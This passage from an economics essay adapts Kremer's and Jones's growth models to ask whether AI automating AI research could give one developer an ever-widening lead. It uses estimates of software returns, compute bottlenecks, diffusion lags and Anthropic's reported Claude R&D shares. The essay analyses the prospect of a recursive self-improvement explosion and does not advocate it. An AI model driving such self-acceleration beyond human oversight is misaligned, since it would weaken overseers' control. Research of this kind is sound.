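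Christiano also offers a rough check on whether population growth accelerated, which does not need detailed data. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. In Kremer's figures, it grew only about 42-fold over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, and the evidence for acceleration nearly disappears. The result depends on the population in AD 1, which nobody knows to within a factor of 1.5.

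David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, objected that Garfinkel's threshold was too high, because growth accelerates if the power is anything above zero, not only if it is 1. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, for world output instead of population and with modern data included. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman conceded that growth may have come in bursts, because his model, fitted to data up to 1700, underpredicted output in 1820. Garfinkel ended up considering a one-off change and a noisy acceleration about equally plausible.

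The dispute matters here because Kremer cites the regions as evidence that his model already applied before 1500, when the figures for world population are weakest. The regions support his model only if population explains their ranking, and Diamond's explanation for the three largest regions doesn't require world population growth to have accelerated.

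## When does a larger research workforce produce a widening gap?

Even if population explains the ranking of the regions, the larger ones would not necessarily have kept pulling further ahead. Extra researchers can produce a lead that grows without limit or one that levels off at a fixed ratio. The outcome depends on how strongly better technology enlarges the workforce, and on whether it makes the next discovery easier or harder. Kremer's simple model assumes very strong feedback on both counts. His general equation, which he took from the economist Charles Jones, allows weaker feedback and shows where the boundary between the two outcomes lies.

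### The feedback exponent

The general equation is

dA/dt = g L^λ A^φ

As before, A is technology and g is research productivity per person, while L, the research workforce, replaces population.

Kremer gives reasons why λ could be above or below 1. People in a large population can specialise and exchange more ideas, and inventors have a bigger market to sell to, which would raise λ above 1. They may also duplicate each other's work, which would lower it below 1. Extra people on the same land also make everyone poorer, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer calculates that this effect would outweigh the extra inventors only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

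If φ is 1, a workforce of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, it adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. If φ is negative, the amount it adds each year also shrinks.

Now let the workforce respond to technology:

L = c A^k

The exponent k is an elasticity, so technology that is 1% better supports a workforce about k% larger. The constant c is the size of the workforce at a given level of technology, and it can differ from one region to another. (It is not the growth coefficient that had the same letter in the regional calculation.) Substituting for L gives

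dA/dt = g c^λ A^m, where m = φ + λk

This m is the feedback exponent: when technology improves by 1%, the yearly additions to it rise by about m%. If m is more than 1, the additions grow faster than technology itself, so technology's growth rate rises. If m is less than 1, they grow more slowly than technology and its growth rate falls.

### Three ways a lead can develop

For any m other than 1, the solution is

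A(t)^(1−m) = A0^(1−m) + (1−m) g c^λ t

where A0 is the technology a region starts with.

When m is above 1, the last term is negative and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. That date comes sooner for a region that starts with better technology or has a larger c, and the ratio of its technology to a slower region's grows without limit as the date approaches. No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but the gap may already be enormous when it does.

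When m is exactly 1, technology grows exponentially at the rate g c^λ. Two regions with the same g and c keep the ratio of technology levels they began with. If one region has a larger c or g, it grows faster permanently, and the ratio of its technology to the other's keeps rising.

When m is below 1, the starting level matters less and less as time passes. Between two regions with the same g, the ratio settles at

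(c1/c2)^(λ/(1−m))

If a region starts ahead but has no advantage in c or g, its lead, measured as a ratio, eventually becomes negligible. Its rival reaches each level of technology a fixed number of years later. A delay of, for example, fifty years gives the leader a small advantage when growth is slowing and a huge one when growth is speeding up.

In the table below, λ is 1 and two regions start with the same technology, but one has twice the workforce at any given level of technology. Technology initially grows by 2% a year in the larger region and 1% in the smaller.

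| Years | Technology ratio, m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 49 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 2.72 | infinite since year 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.36 | 22,000 | |
| Eventually | 4 | no limit | |

The simplest case with an m of 0.5 has workforces of fixed size, so that k is 0, and a φ of 0.5. A region with twice as many researchers then ends up with 2^(1/0.5), or 4, times the technology of the smaller region, and the ratio stays there. Its lead in years keeps growing, because the smaller region takes twice as long to reach any given level. But the gap doesn't diverge in the sense that matters here, because the ratio stops rising.

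After 25 years the three ratios are close together, so someone who measured two regions only once, at that point, could probably not tell which value of m applied.

### How strong was the feedback in prehistory?

Under the Malthusian response, population rises k = 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms, where 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer calls one-third a "generous" estimate of that share. Landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest, and even in very poor economies, people also do work other than farming, such as making clothes and shelter. With a share of one-third, k is 3. The constant c is proportional to a region's land area.

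Such a large k makes divergence easy to get. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, so that existing technology neither helps nor hinders discovery, m is 3. Kremer's simple model sets φ to 1, which gives an m of 4. With λ at 1, φ would have to fall to −2 to bring m down to 1.

Kremer also estimates the two parameters together and gets a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, which again give an m of 4. This is not independent confirmation, because the estimate assumes a fixed relation between m and k. In the general model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power (m−1)/k. Kremer's estimate assumes that this power is 1, as in his simple model, so m has to equal 1 + k.

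When he estimated the power from the population data, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, which imply an m between 3.7 and 5.3. Garfinkel's fits to the figures before 1700 gave powers from about −0.2 to 0.5, which imply an m between 0.4 and 2.5. So in this model, the dispute over whether ancient growth accelerated is a dispute over whether m was above 1.

A high m would not by itself show that a larger population made technology grow faster. With φ at 4 and λ at 0, m is also 4, but technology speeds up on its own, regardless of the number of inventors. Kremer rejects this possibility because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 that would have made its growth rate eight times as high. He rules out any φ above 1 on similar grounds. Growth in income per head rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, and with φ above 1 it should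 have risen by even more in the twentieth, but it did not. He admits that φ might have been about 4 until recently and then fallen, but finds this implausible.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Modern research records offer another way to estimate φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares American research effort with the growth it produced. The paper measures growth using total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines do not account for. It measures effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired.

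The number of US researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth stayed level or fell. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

Bloom and colleagues looked at particular products and firms because some economists had argued that totals like these are misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the research on each might be no greater than before and just as productive. But research productivity fell in computer chips, in most of their measures for crops and in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, so a growing variety of products can't be the main explanation.

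"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" summarises the decline with a number β, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1%. If λ is 1, β equals 1 − φ. For the whole American economy, β is 3.4, so φ is −2.4. For computer chips, β is only 0.2, so φ is 0.8. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but the number of transistors on a chip was growing by about 35% a year, so the fall was small for each percentage point of progress. φ can therefore be close to 1 even in a field that needs 18 times as many researchers as it once did.

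If we put the figure for the whole economy into the prehistoric model, with k at 3, m is −2.4 + 3, or 0.6, and a larger region's lead would be bounded. But the estimate is sensitive to how we count researchers. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the earnings of an equally able researcher rose faster than the figures suggest. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) added one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this, and β fell to 2.5. Dividing by national income per person instead gave a β of 2.6. With these values, m is 1.5 or 1.4, and a lead would grow without limit.

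Garfinkel had warned of something similar in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He reports that with newer data for a key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth, depending on the estimation method. He also suspects, after what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, that the model exaggerates how much of premodern growth came from innovation.

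Land's share matters as much as β does. If that share was a quarter instead of a third, k is 4, and even a β of 3.4 gives an m of 1.6. Kremer also considers an economy with capital in which land's share is 0.1. In that case k is 10, and none of these estimates of β brings m near 1.

Uncertainty about λ, however, doesn't matter here, because m is above 1 whenever k is larger than the ratio (1−φ)/λ. When growth is steady, we can estimate this ratio from the American figures, though not φ or λ separately. It is 3.4 or about 2.5, depending on how one counts researchers. In Oceania, the number of types of fishing tool rose with population to the power 0.27, which gives a ratio of about 3.7. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since a count of tool types is very different from productivity, but it is another reason to doubt that k was comfortably above the ratio.

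All this assumes that φ was the same for the first farmers as for American laboratories after 1930. Nobody has shown that, and Kremer suggests that φ may have been temporarily high around the time farming was invented.

### Why the regions cannot settle it

A larger region comes out ahead whether the lead is bounded or unbounded, so we can't use the ranking of the five regions to decide between the two. To see whether their densities help, we can repeat Kremer's regional calculation with weaker feedback. The figures below keep his starting density, land areas and 11,500 years, with λ at 1 and k at 3. For each m, we choose the research productivity that brings the Old World to its observed density in 1500.

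| m | Americas, people per km² in 1500 | Australia, people per km² in 1500 | Old World population in AD 1 | Eventual technology ratio, Old World to Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Kremer) | 0.056 | 0.034 | 19 million | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.042 | 157 million | no limit |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.049 | 211 million | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.051 | 220 million | 2,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.058 | 248 million | 7 |
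| Kremer's data | 0.36 | 0.026 | most of 170 million | |

Weaker feedback removes two of the worst errors in Kremer's version. The model no longer predicts far too few people in the Americas, and it no longer places nearly all of the Old World's growth in the last few centuries. The fit is also less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. With m at 0.9, raising research productivity by 1% raises the Old World's density in 1500 by about 5%, while the same change in Kremer's version makes the population infinite before that date. The fit for Australia is somewhat worse, perhaps because its land is poor.

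So the data favour an m well below 4, but they don't show whether it was above or below 1. The American density fits best with m just below 1, and the population in AD 1 with m around 1.5. Both figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily, and higher estimates of the American population would favour a lower m.

Even a bounded lead can become very large. The Old World has 2.2 times as much land as the Americas. With m at 0.9, the technology ratio eventually levels off at about 2,500, the tenth power of the land ratio. In 1500, however, the Old World's technology is only 2.4 times as productive as that of the Americas, and the ratio would take some 700,000 years of continued isolation to reach 1,000. With m at 1, the gap grows for ever, but the ratio in 1500 is 2.5, which no archaeologist could distinguish from 2.4.

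Conversely, if the same densities fit an m of 0.6, the Old World already had almost a third of all the lead it would ever get. Every row of the table predicts a ranking by size, so the ranking gives no reason to expect divergence rather than a small, bounded lead.

### Why the loop broke

Whatever value m had in prehistory, it changed later because k changed. The Malthusian response worked only while population could keep up with technology. With land's share at one-third, population must grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per head from rising. Population could easily grow that fast when technology improved by a few hundredths of one per cent a year. If technology improved by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%, and in Kremer's figures the world's population never grew much faster than 2% a year, a rate it reached in the 1960s.

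In Kremer's fuller model, the loop therefore ends itself. Once births can no longer keep pace with technology, incomes rise until they bring on the demographic transition, in which richer people have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations that economists have offered: higher wages mean parents give up more pay for each hour they spend raising children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, people get more education, and wealth passes differently between generations.

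Davidson estimates that better technology stopped leading to larger populations in the richest economies around 1880. Consistent with this, income per head in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1900, without speeding up.

In the equation, k fell towards zero and m fell towards φ. Any φ below 1 then gives a bounded lead, even a value that would have produced divergence in prehistory. With the β of 3.4 for the American economy, a country cut off from everyone else's ideas and with twice as many researchers as its rival would end up with technology only 23% more productive. In a Malthusian world where land's share was a quarter, the same β would have let the larger country's lead grow without limit.

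### Growth when the workforce no longer responds

Jones's model describes what happens next. Suppose the workforce grows at a rate n for reasons unrelated to technology. The growth rate of technology is g L^λ A^(φ−1), and it stays constant only if the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of discovery. That happens when

growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

A larger workforce leads to a higher level of technology, but no longer to faster growth in the long run. Faster growth requires a workforce that grows faster. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

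If λ is 1 and β is 3.4, a research workforce growing by 1% a year, which is Kremer's figure for population growth in the advanced economies, would improve technology by only about 0.3% a year. Technology in the United States improved much faster because the country's research effort grew by 4.3% a year. Most of that growth must have come from putting a larger share of the economy into research, and that share cannot rise forever. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible if researchers remain human and populations stop growing.

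In Jones's equation with m below 1, a lead can keep widening only if the leader's research workforce keeps growing faster than the follower's. If one country's research effort grew by 10% a year and an isolated rival's by 5%, again with a β of 3.4, the ratio between their technologies would rise by about 1.5% a year and double every 47 years. The ratio would stop rising as soon as research effort grew at the same rate in both countries.

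## Does an AI leader's research workforce accumulate as a population did?

The prehistoric loop broke because births could not keep up with technology. AI developers don't face that limit. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips can support, and every copy starts with everything the model learned in training.

The number of AI copies a company can run depends on its computing power and how much of it each copy uses. Better software reduces what each copy uses, and revenue from better models can pay for more computing power, so the workforce can accumulate.

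Suppose first that the stock of chips is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning the amount of AI research work that one chip supports. Doubling A doubles the workforce, so k (how strongly the workforce grows when technology improves) is about 1. The feedback exponent m = φ + λk becomes φ + λ, which is above 1 when

r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

In prehistory k was about 3 if land's share of output was one-third, so r only had to exceed one-third. Software progress on fixed chips has to meet a much higher threshold before a lead can grow without limit. But the loop can run far faster, because an owner can install better software on every chip without waiting for a new generation of people to grow up.

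If r is below 1, the gap between two isolated developers settles at a fixed ratio. With k at 1, the earlier formula for that ratio simplifies to

(hardware ratio)^(r/(1−r))

At an r of 0.5, a developer with twice the hardware ends up with software twice as efficient. At 0.8 the software is 16 times as efficient, and at 0.9 it is 512 times. So the eventual gap can be enormous even if r is below 1, although it could take a very long time to grow that large.

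### The return to software research

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Bloom and colleagues' figures correspond to an r of about 0.3 for the whole American economy and about 5 for computer chips.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating such returns and describes how hard it is to choose good measures of research inputs and outputs. Several researchers have since applied the idea to AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The "explosion" is an acceleration that sustains itself through software alone. Other estimates come from *How quick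 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The newest is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also collects the earlier ones.

The last column applies the formula above to the lowest value in each range.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Eventual efficiency ratio from twice the hardware, at the lowest r |
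|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | no limit |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 6.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | no limit |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.8 |

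Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The evidence is therefore compatible with both a lead that never stops growing and one that levels off at less than double.

Tadepalli's calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. Its main input is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download. With the effect of better chips removed, efficiency more than tripled each year. Tadepalli combined this with three slower estimates based on the cost of training and got about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives 1.07. The estimate from model prices alone would have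 given 1.36.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get an r of exactly 1 from different inputs. They assume that training efficiency and research effort, which counts both staff and computing power, each triple every year. But the published estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If research effort still triples, those extremes give an r of 0.37 and 2.1.

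Research effort may also be growing faster than staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Counting that work would lower r, unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

### When AI can do only part of the research

The equation for r treats the research workforce as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

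In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. As AI takes over more tasks, the human staff concentrate on the rest. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, then even an unlimited number of AI workers can multiply research output by at most

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If no amount of extra work can make up for a missing task, σ is 0. Automating half of the tasks then at most doubles research output, and automating 90% multiplies it by at most ten. Tadepalli's preferred value for σ is 0.61, which raises those limits to about 6 and 370.

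Acceleration now sustains itself only if efficiency improves fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce (the old condition on r) and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast this automation happens from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

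This gives the second requirement a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Like r, this return must exceed 1. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker requirement in 80% of the simulations.

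The estimate for the second requirement rests on the idea that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. That seems doubtful for research. An experienced scientist may need only an hour to see that a line of work is hopeless, and an AI system that can write software for days may still get this wrong.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) has raised a more general objection, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI labour grows much faster than human labour, the work that still needs people becomes a bottleneck, and each extra unit of AI labour adds less to research. While some essential tasks still need humans, this problem remains even if investors can add labour for as long as it pays, as Shulman expects.

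Davidson and Houlden consider what might happen after AI can do all of the research. They guess there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. These are judgements informed by a model, and Jones's bottleneck would delay the stage they describe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long some research tasks will still need humans. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can begin before those tasks disappear if they shrink quickly enough.

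Cunningham and colleagues roughly checked whether acceleration has already begun. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training hardware, and a more capable AI makes research more productive. Progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

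They then compared two models from the AI company Anthropic, 16 points apart. Staff at Anthropic had reported that using its AI made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole improvement were real, it would amount to about 9% per point:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself, but they expect the effect of each point to rise as models improve. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the present value further below the threshold.

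Their equations give another way to gauge how far away the threshold is. The productivity gain per point of capability is the number of extra copies that point is worth, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. The first number is between about 0.15 and 0.3, according to estimates from 2023. For the gain to reach 0.15, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending at the higher estimate, and practically all of it at the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the actual share but think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. Their estimates of what a point of capability is worth are old, though, and come from two separate studies.

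### Do experiments need scarce chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments and other development work. A company that multiplied its AI researchers without buying chips might find that most of them were waiting for their experiments to run. (The researchers themselves also need chips.)

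Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run the AI researchers, so the 49% figure doesn't reflect a shortage of chips for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power. If they can, a larger workforce might manage with the same chips, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu's main model suggests that the two are strong substitutes. Their alternative model assumes that the experiments that matter grow with the size of the best AI models. It gives an elasticity of substitution near zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing unless computing power grows too. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on computing power and wages are limited.

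In the summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply to the worry about experiments. They point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This is a good answer if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but a much weaker one if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model.

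There is some evidence that size matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms make no difference until the company buys more chips. However, they also suggest that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips stopped becoming more plentiful, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them.

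If experiments at full scale are the limit, better software barely enlarges the effective workforce, and k on fixed hardware falls towards zero. A developer with twice its rival's chips would then end up with software about 2^r times as efficient as its rival's, or 2.1 times with Tadepalli's central estimate. That is a real advantage, but it would stop growing unless the leader kept adding chips faster than its rival.

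### Turning better models into more chips

Revenue could supply those chips. Suppose software that is 1% better earns enough to buy h% more hardware. Then k is 1 + h when software also enlarges the workforce directly, and an isolated lead diverges if

r > 1/(1 + h)

If h is 0.5, for example, r needs to exceed only 0.67, so even the central estimate from computer chess would be high enough. If experiments are the limit, k equals h, and r would have to exceed 1/h, which is 2 when h is 0.5.

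There is no good estimate of h. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These similar rates don't show that one caused the other, because outside investors have paid for much of what the companies spend. A leader might attract more investment because it is ahead, but investors may also fund a follower that they think can catch up.

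Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software. Companies need electricity and places to build data centres, and local opposition helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

Unlike the Old World and Tasmania, which did not compete for land while they were separate, AI developers compete for the same chips. When chips are in short supply, a leader that can pay more may enlarge its own workforce and leave fewer chips for a follower to buy.

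### Would copies think alike?

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, each additional person adds an independent chance of an invention. People differ in what they know and notice, so one may succeed where another would never have tried. A thousand copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may miss the same ideas.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the problems in a field are impossible for a model, however often it tries, and that each copy has a 20% chance of solving each of the others. One copy then solves 10% of the problems on average. We can compare these copies with people who each have a 10% chance of solving any given problem, independently of one another.

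| Researchers working on each problem | Share solved by copies | Share solved by independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 50% | more than 99.9% |

With a hundred researchers on each problem, adding more copies achieves nothing, and the company needs a different model. These numbers are invented, and extra copies would help more in real research. Models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary. An owner can also give copies different instructions and information, or run several different models. As in the experiments on human groups, contact between the copies might reduce this variety if they all adopt the first good idea that one of them finds.

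Similar thinking among copies also matters less when a company has many separate problems to work on. Two copies that think alike can still test two different ideas, which is how Shulman expects extra copies to be useful. Routine engineering probably offers many such problems. A million copies are harder to use well on a few deep questions about how a model should learn.

Even people get in each other's way when many work in parallel. Erdil and colleagues describe an analysis of many earlier estimates from research outside AI. It found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort (a λ below 1).

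Estimates of r already include any duplication of effort among past researchers, but those researchers were not copies of each other. Because r is proportional to λ, if Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is right for human researchers and λ is only 10% lower for AI copies, r falls to 0.96 and a lead on fixed hardware is bounded. Better coordination among copies could raise λ. A follower with fewer copies of a different model might also solve problems that the leader's copies keep failing to solve.

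### How much AI research does AI already do?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to help build their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much AI research Claude does, how well people oversee it, and how the company uses its computing power.

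According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5.

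Anthropic calculated these figures itself from internal records such as messages between staff. Tadepalli adds that the company divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, but published only the overall shares. Outsiders therefore can't check which tasks Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

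The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable even if the exact numbers are unreliable. But these figures are shares of the work, and people still spend some time supervising the tasks that Claude leads. Even if Claude did 26% of the tasks with no human help, which Anthropic does not claim, research output in Tadepalli's model could reach at most about 2.2 times what people could achieve alone. If extra work on one task could not make up at all for less work on another, the limit would be 1.35 times.

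Anthropic also had about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer) doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This is the best available picture of a copied research workforce. We can't count the agents as 30,000 researchers, because the figure doesn't measure how useful each agent is or how much of their work overlaps.

Anthropic's earlier figures show how speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole job by less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the company's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By June, people could not review the code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's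 law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes half of a project's time, even writing it instantly only doubles the project's speed.

Other measures of productivity are no easier to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, METR cites its own research on how difficult it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also criticises the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating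 all of it.

Tests of research ability give mixed results too. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at improving a well-defined piece of software, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. In one comparison by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. A study of four attempts to have AI do research on its own found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

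The difference between these tasks affects what kind of lead AI could give a developer. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI may first speed up work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster. Some of those gains have low limits. A program that already uses a chip at half of its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. A leader could pull ahead quickly on such problems and then slow down until AI can also help with the harder ones.

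Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators see its internal data, and one outside assessment has already appeared, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had much more access than the public has. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

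## Would an AI leader be isolated enough for its lead to widen?

A developer that can copy its rival's discoveries is like Belgium, which grew rich on other people's inventions, rather than isolated Tasmania. Kremer claims a scale effect only where technology cannot spread. He adds that a country might reasonably let its citizens have small families and free-ride on what others invent.

AI developers learn a great deal from each other. Whether the leader can still extend its lead depends on how long the others take to copy its advances and how much progress it makes in the meantime.

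### What contact did for Britain and Japan

The sea cut off Britain and Japan, Kremer's two weaker cases, but both later regained contact. In Britain, migrants from the continent brought farming and then metalworking. In Japan, he writes, the early inhabitants lived in pits or caves and left none of the bone or horn objects typical of neolithic people elsewhere, until migrants brought more advanced technology from Korea and China.

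Kremer took both accounts from a 1987 encyclopaedia, and only the British one has held up well. Ancient DNA shows that Britain's first farmers descended mostly from people on the continent. A second group of migrants, who arrived at about the time of the first metal tools, replaced around nine-tenths of the island's ancestry within a few centuries. Japan's early inhabitants were much less backward than Kremer thought. The Jōmon people made some of the world's oldest pottery and carved fish hooks and harpoons from bone and antler. But migrants from the Korean peninsula did bring paddy rice farming and metalworking to Japan in the first millennium BC.

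In both countries, important technologies arrived with people who already had them. Britain caught up technologically, but the descendants of its earlier inhabitants became a small minority. Contact can therefore close the gap between two regions without much benefiting the people who were behind.

### What a fixed lag does to a lead

The diffusion lag is the time between a leader's first use of a technology and a follower's. If capability doubles every T months and the follower is D months behind, then

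leader's advantage = 2^(D/T)

Capability here means something we can measure as a ratio, such as the amount of research that one chip supports.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage at a 4-month lag | At a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

The same lag can leave a follower slightly or far behind, depending on the pace of progress. Farming took thousands of years to spread from the Near East to Britain. On Kremer's figures, technology was then improving by only about 0.012% a year, so even a 6,000-year delay would have put a region behind by a factor of about 2. If AI capability doubles every four months, a four-month delay produces the same gap.

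If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the ratio of their technology levels is constant while growth is steady, however long the lag is. The ratio rises when growth accelerates, as it does in Kremer's model of prehistory.

In the earlier example, one region has twice the workforce of the other at any given level of technology. To see how much copying helps, suppose the smaller region can now copy everything the larger one knew five years ago but adds nothing of its own. The table gives the ratio between their technologies, again with λ at 1.

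| Year | m = 1, isolated | m = 1, copying | m = 2, isolated | m = 2, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 49 | 1.63 | 1.11 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 49.9 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 250 | 51 |

When the feedback exponent m is 1, copying stops the divergence. When m is 0.5, the ratio shrinks to about 1.05 after a century. When m is 2, copying makes the gap much smaller at every date, but it still grows without limit.

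So when m is above 1, the follower has to copy faster as capability growth speeds up, or the leader's advantage will widen. For the advantage to stay at 1.26, copying can take four months when capability doubles every year, but only ten days when it doubles every month.

### Davidson's case for one country outgrowing the rest

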